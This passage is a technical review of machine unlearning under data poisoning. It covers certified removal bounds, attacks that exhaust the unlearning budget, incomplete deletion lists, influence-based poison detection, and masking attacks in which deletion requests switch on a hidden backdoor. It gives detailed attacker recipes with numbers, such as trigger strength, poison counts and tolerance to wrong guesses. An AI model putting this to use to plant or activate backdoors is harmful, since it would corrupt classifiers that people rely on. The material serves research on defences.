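The worst-case total grows in proportion to the number of deletions when the owner deletes examples one at a time, but with the square of that number when the owner deletes them in a batch, because a batch update calculates the curvature only once.

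In linear regression, the second derivative of the loss is constant, so γ and both bounds are zero. The leave-out update therefore satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and no random term.

### How many removals the budget allows

Guo and colleagues tested the scheme on four logistic regression tasks. In three of them, a neural network first turned each image or sentence into a list of features.

| Task | Source of the features | Time for one removal | Time to retrain |
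|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 3 and 8 (MNIST) | raw pixels | 0.04 s | 15.6 s |
| Types of scene (LSUN) | network trained on other images | 0.48 s | 124 s |
| Positive or negative film reviews (SST) | language model trained on public text | 0.07 s | 61.5 s |
| House numbers (SVHN) | differentially private network | 0.27 s | 1.5 hours |

The number of removals possible before retraining depends on how much accuracy the owner will give up. A larger σ increases the budget and a larger λ shortens the steps, but both can make the model less accurate. On LSUN, with a million images, an ordinary model was 88.6% accurate, compared with 83.3% for a model that could handle more than 10,000 removals before retraining.

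On the house-number task, using a differentially private network for the features and certified removal for the final linear layer was more accurate than making the whole model differentially private. At a total ε of about 0.1 and with support for ten removals, the combined approach was 71.2% accurate, compared with 22.7% for the fully private network.

Some removals also use more of the budget than others. In the digit task, removing oddly shaped 3s and 8s required the longest steps, while removing typical ones hardly moved the weights. An attacker can therefore use up the budget quickly by planting unusual examples.

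### What the certificate does to a backdoor

When the trigger word also appeared in 40 genuine spam messages, the leave-out update left the backdoor working. The scheme would have rejected that update. It moved the word's weight by 2.18, so the data-dependent bound for this weight alone is ¼ × 40 × 2.18², or about 48, which exceeds the budget of 2.3 at σ = 10. The owner would have had to retrain, which removes the backdoor.

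A phrase that no remaining message contains uses much less of the budget, because changing its weight does not change any remaining message's score and so adds nothing to Xs. This lower use is appropriate because the leave-out update is exact for such a weight.

However, the random term also gives unused phrases nonzero weights. Retraining without noise gives "heron ledger 88" a weight of zero. With the random term, the minimum is where the ridge penalty balances b, so the weight is −b divided by the strength of the penalty. With 12,000 messages, λ = 0.001 and σ = 10, the weight is typically about 0.8 in size and can be positive or negative. An attacker cannot choose the sign in advance, but could send test messages to find helpful phrases, even without having planted anything.

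The bounds also require feature vectors to stay within a length limit. The single poison with a trigger value of 10 would exceed it, so the bounds would no longer apply. The owner has to rescale or reject such inputs before training.

### The bound must belong to the update

The certificate is valid only if the bound was derived for the update that the owner actually runs. At the end of a full-Hessian step s = H⁻¹g_T, the curvature that will leave with the forget set adds a second term to the residual:

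−H_T s

Guo and colleagues' bounds leave this term out because it does not arise in the leave-out update.

In linear regression, an owner who combined the full-Hessian update with the certified-removal bound would always calculate a residual of zero. In the ten-poison regression, the actual residual has a length of 2.3 and the attack success rate is still 100%. The owner would therefore certify a model with a working backdoor at ε = 0, which is supposed to mean perfect removal.

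The combination can also fail in logistic regression. The full-Hessian update moves the "invoice" weight by 0.6. The data-dependent bound for a step of that size is 0.90, but the residual is 0.94. High leverage makes the problem worse because it shortens the full-Hessian step, which lowers the calculated bound, while the missing term can account for nearly all of the forget set's gradient. The owner can repair the bound by adding the length of H_T s, which is 0.9 here and brings the total to 1.8.

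*Hard to Forget* has this mismatch in its written description of the method. Marchant and colleagues define the update with the inverse Hessian of the loss on all the data, and their algorithm computes the step before removing the forget set. They then use the bound for the leave-out update. They haven't specified in the main text or appendices which Hessian the experiments used, so one would have to check the accompanying code. The mismatch probably matters little for their main finding. They deleted examples one at a time, and for a single example the leave-out step is usually longer, so the correct update would, if anything, have used up the budget sooner.

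### The slow-down attack

In the slow-down attack in *Hard to Forget*, the attacker controls several users and wants each deletion of their data to use as much of the budget as possible. The attacker therefore chooses the planted examples to

maximise ‖X‖ × ‖s‖ × ‖Xs‖

which is the data-dependent bound without the constant γ.

The attacker starts from ordinary examples and may change their features but not their labels. In the main tests, the changes to one example could total at most one twentieth of the number of features. For an image of 784 pixels, that is equivalent to turning 39 pixels from black to white. Pixel values had to stay in their normal range, and the poisons made up less than 1% of the training set. The attack makes ten rounds of small changes that increase the objective, moving the examples back to the nearest permitted values after each round.

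The objective is slow to compute because it involves all the remaining data and because changing the poisons also changes the trained model. Marchant and colleagues tried two simpler objectives and also tried treating the model as fixed. They measured how many deletions the owner could handle before the first retraining. For the digits 3 and 8, this was about 132 without an attack.

| What the attacker maximises | Deletions before retraining (time to prepare the attack) | The same, treating the model as fixed |
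|---|---|---|
| Data-dependent bound | 7.0 (39 s) | 7.1 (24 s) |
| Length of the update step | 8.0 (29 s) | 8.2 (9 s) |
| Length of the forget set's gradient | 16.3 (23 s) | 19.2 (4 s) |

Treating the model as fixed made almost no difference for the first two objectives, probably because so few poisons hardly change the model. The last objective does not require the Hessian but still made retraining happen almost seven times sooner.

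For the other datasets, the attacker maximised the length of the step and treated the model as fixed. This white-box attacker saw the other users' data and the model but not the random vector b. All four tests used logistic regression with ε = 1, δ = 0.0001, λ = 0.001 and σ = 10.

| Dataset | Deletions before retraining, no attack | Deletions before retraining, with attack | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
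| MNIST, digits 3 and 8 | 132 | 8.2 | 94% |
| Human activity from phone sensors | 42.2 | 9.0 | 79% |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 71.6 | 18.5 | 74% |
| Fashion-MNIST, types of clothing | 119 | 38.9 | 67% |

An attacker with substitute data did nearly as well on both digit tasks. The poisons changed the models' accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, so checking accuracy would not have revealed them. The figures for the digits 3 and 8 imply that an ordinary deletion used about 0.017 of the budget of about 2.3, while a poisoned one used about 0.25.

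The more the attacker could change the images, the fewer deletions the owner of the digit model could handle before retraining. When the attacker could change them only a tenth as much, the owner handled 72 deletions. With no limit on the changes, the number fell to 3.5, but the images no longer looked like digits.

The model's owner can resist the attack by choosing a larger λ or σ. With λ = 0.01 and σ = 10, the digit model could handle 1,640 ordinary deletions or 512 poisoned ones before retraining, but its accuracy was 92.6% instead of 95.4%. With λ = 0.0001 and σ = 1, accuracy was 96.8%, but the first poisoned deletion always led to retraining.

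Even under a successful attack, the scheme is faster than retraining for every request. Across 500 poisoned deletions from the digit model, 7.7% led to retraining, compared with 0.7% of ordinary deletions. By Guo and colleagues' timings for the same two digits, the average deletion would take about 1.2 seconds under attack and 0.14 seconds otherwise, while retraining takes 15.6 seconds. An owner who removes all the poisons in a single batch retrains at most once. The attack is a bigger threat to a service that has to answer deletion requests separately and promptly.

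Marchant and colleagues aimed the attack at algorithms whose running time depends on the data. In *Descent-to-Delete*, Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2021) designed deletion algorithms for convex models that can handle any number of adversarial requests without the time per deletion growing. According to *Hard to Forget*, nobody had yet tested that approach on data, and it relies on bounds that do not adapt to the data, a kind that Guo and colleagues had found too loose to be practical.

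### Requests that depend on the model

The certificate also assumes that deletion requests don't depend on the model, but real requests may. In an example from *Forget Unlearning* (2022), researchers demonstrate a privacy attack on a public model, and the people it exposes ask for deletion as a result. Gupta and colleagues studied such adaptive requests in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021).

The guarantee in Guo and colleagues' scheme can break because the owner draws the random term b once and keeps it through every update. Suppose a phrase appears in no message, so its weight depends only on b. A user looks at the published weights and asks the owner to delete message A if that weight is positive, or message B if it is negative. The update does not change the weight's sign, so anyone who learns that message A was deleted knows that the phrase's weight is positive in the updated model.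 A model retrained with a new b would have a negative weight half the time, whichever message the user had chosen. Given that A was deleted, the probability of a negative weight is therefore zero for the updated model and one half for the retrained model, a difference that no small ε and δ allow.

The same problem can arise without a hostile user. An owner who finds poisons by tracing the model's mistakes back to training examples has also chosen the forget set by looking at the model. In practice the forget set may reveal very little about b, but the proof no longer applies. Retraining with a new random vector restores the guarantee.

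Papers define adaptive deletion requests differently. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) calls requests nonadaptive if the training data and the first model determine the whole sequence. The user in the example is nonadaptive by that definition, yet the certificate fails. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* calls requests adaptive if they depend in any way on published models, which is the safer definition for a scheme that reuses its noise.

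Gupta and colleagues focused mainly on non-convex models. They showed that earlier methods for these models fail when deletion requests are adaptive, and demonstrated an attack on SISA, which splits the data into parts and retrains only the parts that lose an example. Their remedy uses differential privacy to limit what the published models reveal about the algorithm's random choices. A guarantee for requests fixed in advance then extends to adaptive ones.

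The owner of a convex model could instead keep the exact weights secret and add fresh noise each time they publish a model. This noise is independent of everything the requester has seen, so a bound on the update's error that holds for every possible forget set is enough to certify removal.

### When there are as many features as examples

Two papers from 2025 add noise to the weights in this way, but they seem to reach different conclusions about how many Newton steps certification requires. Both study models in which the number of features d grows in proportion to the number of examples n. Text classifiers such as the Enron spam filter are close to this situation. Linear regression is again an exception, because one Newton step is exact.

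*Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) first explains why an earlier analysis by Sekhari and colleagues (2021) does not apply. The earlier analysis assumes that each example's loss curves strongly in every direction. In logistic regression, an example's loss curves in only one direction, apart from its share of the ridge term, which shrinks as n grows. With realistic values, the earlier bound on the error of one step increases with n instead of approaching zero.

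Zou and colleagues then proved that the error after one leave-out step is at most of order √(m³/n) for m deletions, ignoring logarithmic factors. A second Newton step reduces the bound to order m³/n. They concluded that, when n is large, the noisy updated model predicts almost as well as the retrained one after two steps but not after one, even for a single deletion.

Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, proved that one step is enough. The papers use the same step and have the same order of error, but they define a certificate differently and therefore use different noise.

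Zou and colleagues require the ratio of the updated and retrained models' probabilities of falling in any given set to stay between e^(−ε) and e^ε, with no δ. Gaussian noise cannot meet this requirement because the ratio grows without bound far from the centre, so they use Laplace noise, whose typical length is d times the error divided by ε. Pandey and colleagues require only that telling the updated model from the retrained one be at least as hard as telling apart two normal distributions whose means differ by ε standard deviations. Gaussian noise meets this requirement with a typical length of √d times the error divided by ε.

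The table shows the difference for one deletion with n = d = 10,000 and ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In both papers' simulations, a feature vector has length about 1, so noise changes a typical score by the noise vector's length divided by √n.

| Method | Error to hide | Length of the noise | Typical change in a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, Laplace noise | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
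| Two steps, Laplace noise | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01 |
| One step, Gaussian noise | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

With one step and Laplace noise, the change in the score stays near 1 however large n becomes. This matches simulations by Pandey and colleagues, who increased n and d together from 500 to 5,000. The loss from Laplace noise stayed about the same, while the loss from Gaussian noise fell roughly in proportion to 1/√d.

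So the papers do not contradict each other, and an owner has to decide which guarantee is strong enough. At ε = 0.75, the value in most of the simulations, a test that wrongly flags a retrained model as updated 5% of the time would correctly flag an updated one at most 19% of the time. This seems adequate for many purposes. The new definition may not be necessary, since Guo and colleagues' version with a small δ also permits Gaussian noise. At δ = 0.0001, their formula would make the noise about 4.4 times as large, but its effect on scores would still shrink as n grows.

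Neither result covers a planted backdoor. Both theorems assume that the examples are drawn independently from one well-behaved distribution, and they allow the guarantee to fail on datasets that this distribution rarely produces. An attacker can create such a dataset. The number of deletions must also be well below n^(1/3) in one paper and n^(1/4) in the other, which are about 22 and 10 for 10,000 examples. Guo and colleagues' guarantee has neither limitation, because it holds for every training set that respects the length limit, and their method retrains the model when the bound is too large.

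## What if the deletion list is incomplete or was written by the attacker?

Retraining is guaranteed to remove a backdoor only if no poisoned examples remain in the training data. The model's owner may fail to find them all, or the attacker may request deletion of other examples and leave the poisoned ones in place. In both cases the retrained model can still have a working backdoor, and an unlearning update that perfectly reproduces the retrained model will also reproduce any backdoor it has.

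### Poisons missing from the list

In the regression with ten poisons and 100 clean examples, suppose the owner finds only some of the poisons and retrains without them.

| Poisons found | Poisons left | Triggered score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | +0.82 |
| 5 | 5 | +0.67 |
| 8 | 2 | +0.34 |
| 9 | 1 | +0.01 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.99 |

If the owner finds and deletes eight of the ten poisons, the effect of all ten on the score falls by only about a quarter, because the few that remain can create most of the backdoor. The attack success rate stays at 100% until the owner finds the last one.

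The same thing happens in neural networks. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, planted 50 triggered images in CIFAR-10 and trained networks on random subsets of the data. Leaving out up to half of the training images, and so about half of the poisons, did not change the network's score for the attacker's label.

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) named this problem in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. Corrective unlearning means removing the harm from manipulated training data when the owner has identified only some of that data. The target is the model that training would produce without any manipulated data, including the examples the owner has not found. An erasure request specifies exactly which data to remove, so the right target there is a model retrained without those data.

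Goel and colleagues tested image networks with a simple backdoor, a white patch covering 0.3% of the pixels. When they manipulated 1% of the training images, retraining without 80% of the manipulated ones was not enough to remove the effect. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also gives 80% as a general threshold, below which existing methods quickly get worse.

The owner could try to use the known poisons to find the rest. Goel and colleagues point out that this may be impossible if the manipulation is subtle, the owner knows few examples of it, and each example has many features. In one of their experiments, the owner had 500 known poisons, but each image had 3,072 features.

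### Methods that need only a partial list

SSD, which shrinks weights that matter mainly to the forget set, was the exception in these tests. It removed the patch backdoor when the owner had identified only 10% of the poisons, but it also made the network noticeably less accurate on ordinary images.

The ten-poison regression shows why this can work. Suppose the owner knows only one of the ten poisons and measures a weight's importance to a set of examples by the average curvature of their loss along that weight. For the ordinary feature, the average is 1 in both the known poison and the full training set. For the trigger, it is 1 in the known poison but only 10/110 in the training set, because 100 of the 110 examples lack the trigger. SSD would therefore leave the ordinary weight unchanged and divide the trigger's weight by 11, reducing it from 1.79 to 0.16. This would remove the backdoor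 by lowering the triggered score from +0.82 to −0.81, whereas retraining without the known poison would lower it only to +0.80.

This works only if the poisons use weights that other examples hardly use. In a second test, Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the images in two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and SSD failed completely. A likely reason is that a mislabelled cat has the same features as any other cat, so no weight is used mainly for the mislabelled images.

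The known poisons must also resemble the missing ones. Goel and colleagues assume that the known poisons are a random sample of all the poisons, as they would be if the owner had carefully checked a random part of the data. An attacker could plant two groups of poisons with unrelated triggers, and an owner who found only the first group would learn nothing about the second trigger.

*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) adapts SSD to partial lists. It measures importance in a way that gives fewer extreme values, so it shrinks fewer weights by mistake. Under its new stopping rule, it shrinks more and more weights until the network's accuracy on the known poisons, measured against their planted labels, falls to a fifth of its original value. Accuracy on the training data is a poor guide to when to stop, because that data still contains the missed poisons and a repaired network should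 disagree with their planted labels.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, using 100, 500 or 1,000 poisons in 50,000 images. A triggered test image counts as healed if the network labels it correctly. The percentages are relative to a network retrained without any of the poisons.

| Method | Healed, average over lists with 10% to 100% of the poisons | Change in ordinary accuracy, same lists | Healed, one known poison |
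|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 18.24% | 0 | 18.24% |
| Retraining without the known poisons | 40.68% | +0.04 points | 19.49% |
| SSD | 83.41% | −5.68 points | 18.24% |
| Potion | 93.72% | −1.41 points | 68.01% |

The average for retraining overstates how well it works with an incomplete list, because one of the ten lists was complete and retraining with a complete list heals 100% by definition. Its average over the nine incomplete lists must be about 34%, compared with 18% for doing nothing.

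Potion also took about 11 seconds on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, compared with 141 seconds for retraining. All these results, like those of Goel and colleagues, come from deep networks. The regression suggests that shrinking weights should work well in a linear model if the trigger has its own feature, but neither paper tested that.

### Why influence scores miss poisons

An owner may begin with one wrong answer and no list at all, for example when an obvious spam message reaches someone's inbox. Influence functions offer a way to trace that answer back to the training examples behind it. Let z be the misclassified input together with the wrong label that the model gave it. The score of training example i is

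∇ℓ(z)·H⁻¹gᵢ

where gᵢ is that example's gradient. H⁻¹gᵢ is the full-Hessian step for deleting example i alone, so the score estimates how much the loss on the wrong label would rise. A high score means that the model would be less inclined to repeat its mistake without that example. The owner ranks the training examples by their scores and inspects or removes the ones at the top.

Each score assumes that all the other examples stay. If a backdoor depends on ten copies of a poison, deleting one changes very little, because the other nine still support it. In the invented regression, retraining without one poison lowers the triggered score by the following amounts.

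| Poisons planted | Drop in the triggered score when one is removed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.018 |
| 30 | 0.002 |

The poisons would still rank first here because all the clean examples fit the same simple rule. Real data include unusual clean examples, some of which can easily have a larger effect than one poison out of 30.

Lin and colleagues tested influence scores on a ResNet-9 image network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 triggered images. They calculated the scores from the average loss on 20 triggered inputs, which should be more reliable than the loss on one. Only 2 of the 20 poisons were among the 190 highest-scoring training images.

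Lin and colleagues also retrained the network without individual images, including every poison, and measured the actual effects. For many poisons, removal had almost as little effect as it did for clean images. The approximation was therefore not the main problem, and a better estimate of the same quantity, such as one from the leave-out update, could not have separated those poisons from clean images.

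Lin and colleagues proposed measuring an example's average effect when it is added to random subsets of the data, some of them small. A small subset may contain few other poisons, so the effect of each one is easier to see. For the 20-poison problem, they trained about 2,500 networks on different subsets. On average, 95% of the images the method flagged were poisons, but it found only 59% of the poisons, which leaves about eight of the 20 in the data.

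Training 2,500 models takes a lot of compute when each is a large network, but it may be practical for linear models. At one second per model, it would take about 42 minutes. Lin and colleagues also tried their method on logistic regression, using 1,000 images of digits. Ten poisoned images with a white square in the corner gave an attack success rate of 65.7%. The subset method tied for first among six ways of ranking the training images, but the six did not include influence scores.

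### Delta-Influence

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) needs one input that the attack has caused the model to misclassify. It measures how influence scores change when that input is changed.

1. Calculate every training example's score for that input and its wrong label.
2. Give the input a random label and alter the image slightly, for example by blurring or rotating it, then calculate the scores again.
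3. Repeat the second step with other alterations.
4. Flag the training examples whose scores drop sharply in nearly all the repetitions.
5. Unlearn the flagged examples, usually by retraining.

In tests, the scores of poisons fell consistently, because the new label breaks the connection between the trigger and the attacker's class. The scores of clean examples showed no clear trend. A clean example's score sometimes fell sharply under one alteration, but rarely under nearly all of them.

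Li and colleagues used a ResNet-18 network and three kinds of poison: a visible patch, a faint pattern across the whole image, and Witches' Brew, which makes small changes to correctly labelled images so that the network misclassifies one chosen test image. The table compares Delta-Influence with EK-FAC, an advanced way of approximating ordinary influence scores in networks, on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images.

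| Poison | Poisons found by EK-FAC | Poisons found by Delta-Influence | Flagged images that were poisons, EK-FAC | Flagged images that were poisons, Delta-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 67.1% | 99.1% | 2.8% | 17.6% |
| Faint pattern | 100% | 100% | 2.9% | 13.3% |
| Witches' Brew | 17.4% | 19.4% | 0.8% | 3.3% |

Both methods flag many clean images. Judging by the percentages, for the faint pattern EK-FAC flagged about 17,000 of the 50,000 training images to catch 500 poisons, while Delta-Influence flagged about 3,800. Retraining still worked well despite these mistakes. SSD and the imitation method SCRUB also removed the poisons' effect, but they reduced the network's accuracy much more than retraining did.

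Retraining without the images that Delta-Influence flagged brought the attack success rate below 5% in all six combinations of poison and dataset, compared with three for the closest competing methods.

The number of missed poisons does not always determine whether an attack still works. In the Witches' Brew test, Delta-Influence found only a fifth of the poisons, yet retraining without that fifth reduced the attack success rate to zero. When Li and colleagues removed the other four fifths instead, the attack still worked every time. With the faint pattern, by contrast, the owner had to find almost every poison to stop the attack.

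Changing the label would not help in linear regression or two-class logistic regression. In these models, the gradient of the loss on an input is always a multiple of its feature vector, and the label affects only the size and sign of that multiple. A new label therefore multiplies every training example's score by the same number, so the owner learns nothing new. Only changes to the input itself could reveal more.

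The owner of a linear spam filter has a simpler option. A message's score is a sum with one term for each word, so the owner can see that "heron ledger 88" pulls the score below zero, then search the training data for every message that contains the phrase. This would be harder if the attacker spread the trigger over many features, as in the attack that uses a single poison in a random direction.

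### When deletion switches the backdoor on

In a masking attack, the attacker plants two sets of training examples. The poisons create a backdoor and the masks cancel it, so the trained model behaves normally. The attacker then asks the owner to erase the masks, perhaps through an ordinary privacy request, and the backdoor starts to work once they are erased.

*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) explains the idea with a linear loss, −yθ·x. For each poison (x, +1), the attacker adds a mask with the same features and the opposite label, (x, −1). Their losses, −θ·x and +θ·x, sum to zero for every θ, so training on both is the same as training on neither. Deleting the mask restores the poison's full effect.

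With squared loss, a poison and its mask do not cancel as completely. Their combined loss is lowest when the score is zero, halfway between the classes, so each pair pulls the triggered score towards the boundary, which can still hide a backdoor. In the invented regression, the masks have the same features as the poisons but the correct label, −1, so an inspector would find nothing wrong with them.

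| Planted examples | Triggered score with the masks | After deleting the masks by the full-Hessian update | After deleting them by the leave-out update or retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 poisons, 10 masks | −0.05 | +0.41 | +0.82 |
| 2 poisons, 4 masks | −0.43 | −0.10 | +0.34 |

An accurate update helps the attacker here. The full-Hessian update moves the weights too little, which let the backdoor survive when the owner listed the poisons for removal. In this case the same error weakens the backdoor. With two poisons and four masks, it prevents the attack, and only the exact methods activate the backdoor.

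Certified removal does not protect the owner either. If retraining without the masks always produces a model with a working backdoor, the certificate guarantees that the updated model also has one with probability at least 1 − δ. Guo and colleagues set δ to 0.0001.

A masking attack also leaves poisons off the deletion list. But before the deletion request, the owner has no wrong answers to investigate, and the masks in the request may look harmless. The attacker also chooses when the backdoor starts to work. Di and colleagues give the example of a content filter that lets a damaging image of a politician through just before an election.

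### Masking attacks in experiments

Di and colleagues tested their attack on a linear support vector machine, so their results are direct evidence about a convex model. The model sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and machines. The attack had no trigger and aimed to make the model misclassify one chosen photograph. Poisons made up 0.2% of the data and masks another 0.2% or 0.4%. The victim deleted the masks by retraining from scratch without them.

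Some masks were copies of the poisons with the opposite label. These are easy to detect because the same image appears twice with different labels. For the others, the attacker kept the correct labels and changed the pixels slightly so that training on them would push the model back towards the right answer for the target photograph.

| Type of mask | Largest change to a pixel (out of 255) | Poisons worked without masks | Masks hid the working poisons | Whole attack worked |
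|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite label | 8 | 70% | 71.5% | 50% |
| Opposite label | 16 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Correct label | 8 | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| Correct label | 16 | 100% | 70% | 70% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. In these successful trials, the model classified the target correctly before the deletion and gave it the attacker's label afterwards. The percentages are rough because each experiment had at most ten trials. Average accuracy stayed between 81.6% and 81.8% in every version of the model, so a test on ordinary photographs would not have revealed the poisons or the activation.

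Di and colleagues also attacked neural networks. The masks hid working poisons at least 70% of the time in four types of network and about 30% of the time in two others. The attack still worked when the victim used an approximate unlearning method instead of retraining. Di and colleagues expect it to work against any method proven to produce a model close to the retrained one.

*UBA-Inf* (Huang, Mao and Zhong, 2024) applied masking to backdoors with a trigger. Each mask starts as an ordinary image with the trigger added and its correct label kept. The attacker uses influence functions to estimate how a small change to the mask would affect the model's loss on triggered inputs with the attacker's label, then changes the mask to raise this loss so that it hides the backdoor better. The attacker does this on a substitute model, without access to the victim's.

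In their main test on CIFAR-10, they trained a deep network with 600 poisons and 200 masks, then deleted the masks by several methods. These included PUMA, an approximate method based on influence functions, and the second-order update of Warnecke and colleagues, which uses the inverse Hessian.

| State of the network | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 21.94% | 93.26% |
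| After retraining | 100% | 93.48% |
| After PUMA | 80.44% | 89.50% |
| After the second-order update | 80.86% | 91.12% |

As in the regression, retraining activated the backdoor more fully than the approximate methods did. Incomplete removal of the masks may not be the only reason, since both approximate methods also lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary images.

Masks also hid the backdoor from three programs that check trained networks for backdoors. After the deletion, the programs could again detect the simple patch trigger, but not a more carefully designed one. An owner who checks a model only before it is deployed could therefore miss both triggers.

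### Deletion requests that contain only clean data

An owner might try to block masking attacks by refusing to delete examples that carry a suspicious pattern. The attack in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) avoids this defence because its deletion request contains only unaltered images.

The attacker adds a faint trigger to some images from the target class and another class, without changing their correct labels. Because the trigger appears in both classes, the network learns only a weak connection between it and the target class. The attacker then requests the deletion of clean images from the other class. Unlearning weakens what the network learned about that class, and the trigger's connection to the target class becomes dominant.

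On CIFAR-10, the deletion raised the attack success rate from 28.3% to between 78.2% and 92.7%, depending on which of five approximate unlearning methods the owner used. On handwritten digits, the rate rose from 27.7% to between 47.6% and 94.2%. All the models were deep networks, and none of the five methods was an influence-function update of the kind that suits linear and logistic regression.

Arazzi and colleagues did not test retraining, and it might not activate this backdoor. In UBA-Inf, deletion removes the images that oppose the backdoor. In this attack, the request leaves out the triggered images of the other class, so a retrained network would still learn from them that the trigger can appear outside the target class. The five approximate methods reduced the network's accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 images from 78.8% to between 0% and 17.6%. The attack may therefore depend on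 methods that forget more than retraining would. If so, an update closer to retraining would protect the owner.

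## How much must the attacker know, and how realistic is that?

An attacker needs very little knowledge to defeat the full-Hessian update, because an ordinary backdoor can survive it by accident if several poisons repeat a rare trigger. The leave-out update is much harder to defeat, because the attacker has to predict how the model will score particular clean examples. "Knowing the unlearning rule" therefore covers several assumptions, some far easier to satisfy than others.

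### What the attacker might need to know

Seven things affect whether a planted backdoor outlives the update:

- The update itself. Several similar poisons can survive both the full-Hessian and the rescaled update. The leave-out update fails only in logistic regression, and only if some clean examples share the trigger.
- The feature map, which is the way the owner's software turns a raw message or image into the numbers that the model receives. It determines which directions a trigger can reach.
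- The spread of the clean data along the trigger's direction, which lowers the poisons' leverage.
- The ridge penalty λ, which lowers it too.
- The limits on inputs. The attacker needs to know how strong a trigger can be in training and also at test time.
- Whether the owner will find the poisons and list all of them for removal.
- Whether the attacker can get examples into the training set at all.

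The attacker doesn't really need to know whether the owner will list the poisons, because the backdoor works if the list is missing or incomplete and may survive even a complete one. But the attacker must be able to insert data. The other five assumptions are less essential than inserting data but more important than knowing about the list, and we can calculate how much a wrong guess about each would matter.

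### How wrong the attacker can be

In the regression with ten poisons and 100 clean examples, the triggered score is about 2μ − 1 before the full-Hessian update and 2μ² − 1 after it, where μ is the group leverage. The backdoor therefore works before the update if μ is above about 0.5 and after it if μ is above about 0.71.

The clean data fix the ordinary feature's weight almost completely, so μ/(1 − μ) is roughly kt²/λ for k poisons with a trigger value of t. This gives two simple conditions:

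- The backdoor works before the update if kt² is greater than about λ.
- It survives the full-Hessian update if kt² is greater than about 2.4λ.

An attacker who doesn't know λ would want a safety margin just to make sure the backdoor works at all. If kt² is at least 2.4 times the minimum needed for the backdoor to work before the update, the backdoor will still work afterward.

The table shows scores from the exact formulas for several versions of the example. A positive score means the attack succeeds. In every version, the poisons and the test input carry the same trigger value.

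| λ | Poisons | Trigger value | Triggered score before the update | Triggered score after the full-Hessian update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | +0.82 | +0.66 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | +0.09 | −0.39 |
| 10 | 21 | 1 | +0.42 | +0.02 |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | +0.81 | +0.64 |
| 10 | 10 | 3, then every input scaled to length 1 | +0.33 | +0.004 |

An attacker who expected λ = 1 when it was actually 10 would have a backdoor that barely works, and the update would remove it. Tripling the trigger value or planting 21 poisons instead of ten fixes this. With a trigger value of 1, the backdoor from ten poisons survives the update for any λ up to about 4.5. With a value of 3, it survives up to about 56, so an attacker who expected λ = 1 could be wrong by a factor of 50 and still succeed.

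The attacker must also be able to apply the stronger trigger at test time. If the trigger has a value of 3 in the poisons but can only reach 1 in the test input, the score at λ = 10 is already −0.32 before the update.

A wrong guess about the clean data has much the same effect as a wrong guess about λ. Suppose λ is 1, but the trigger feature is +0.3 in half of the clean examples in each class and −0.3 in the other half, rather than zero in all of them. These values add 100 × 0.09 = 9 units of curvature along the trigger, which brings the total without the poisons to 10. The triggered score is then +0.05 before the update and −0.44 after it, close to the results for λ = 10.

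A wrong guess of λ weakens the attack less in logistic regression than in linear regression. With λ = 1, about 63 poisons that contain only the trigger give the logistic model a margin of 3. After the full-Hessian update, the model still gives the attacker's label a probability of 90%, whereas a retrained model would give it 50%. If λ is actually 10, the margin falls only to 1.3, because a lower margin makes the model less confident about the poisons and each poison then has a stronger effect on the weights. The probability after the update is then 66%.

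The attack on the leave-out update tolerates much less error. In the earlier example, the trigger was a word that also appeared in 40 genuine spam messages, whose other words scored +4. After the update, a milder spam message with the word scored −0.82 and got past the filter. Suppose the attacker plants the same 48 poisons, but the other words in the genuine messages score only +3. The leave-out update then raises the word's weight to −0.73, and the milder message scores +0.28, so the filter catches it. The full-Hessian update would leave the weight at −2.23, and the message would still get through. If the other words score +5, the backdoor survives both updates. Against the leave-out update, the attacker therefore has to estimate the clean scores well, or at least know whether the estimate is likely to be too high or too low.

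### What published attackers know

The best test of partial knowledge on a convex model comes from *Hard to Forget*, which presents the attack that slows unlearning. The paper compares the white-box attacker with a grey-box attacker, who knows the type of model but must prepare the poisons with substitute data. The measure is again the number of deletions before the first retraining, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

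| Task | No attack | White-box | Grey-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten digits | 71.6 | 18.5 | 19.0 |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 132 | 8.15 | 7.88 |

Losing access to the real data made almost no difference. However, the substitute data came from the test half of the same image collection, so they were about as good as substitutes can be. The grey-box attacker also knew which unlearning algorithm to attack. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker can replace the clean data, but it provides little evidence about whether an attacker could guess the update or λ.

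Peinemann and colleagues' one-poison attack on linear regression has to hit an exact prediction, so the attacker normally queries the poisoned model to tune the trigger. They also tested attackers who could not query the model and used the known labels instead, and these attackers were less accurate. As in the ten-poison regression, a stronger poison partly made up for the missing knowledge. Here that meant a longer poison, which recovered some of the accuracy because the model then predicted the poison's own label more closely.

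The other evidence comes from masking attacks on neural networks. In UBA-Inf, Huang and colleagues gave the attacker a tenth of the training data and a substitute network. By their account, the earlier attack in *Hidden Poison* required exact white-box knowledge. They tried three substitute networks against three victim networks on CIFAR-10. Across all nine combinations, the attack succeeded 16% to 28% of the time before deletion and 75% to 90% of the time after unlearning with PUMA, an influence-based method. Knowing the victim's type of network did not help, since in both cases where the substitute had the same design as the victim, it gave the lowest success rate of the three.

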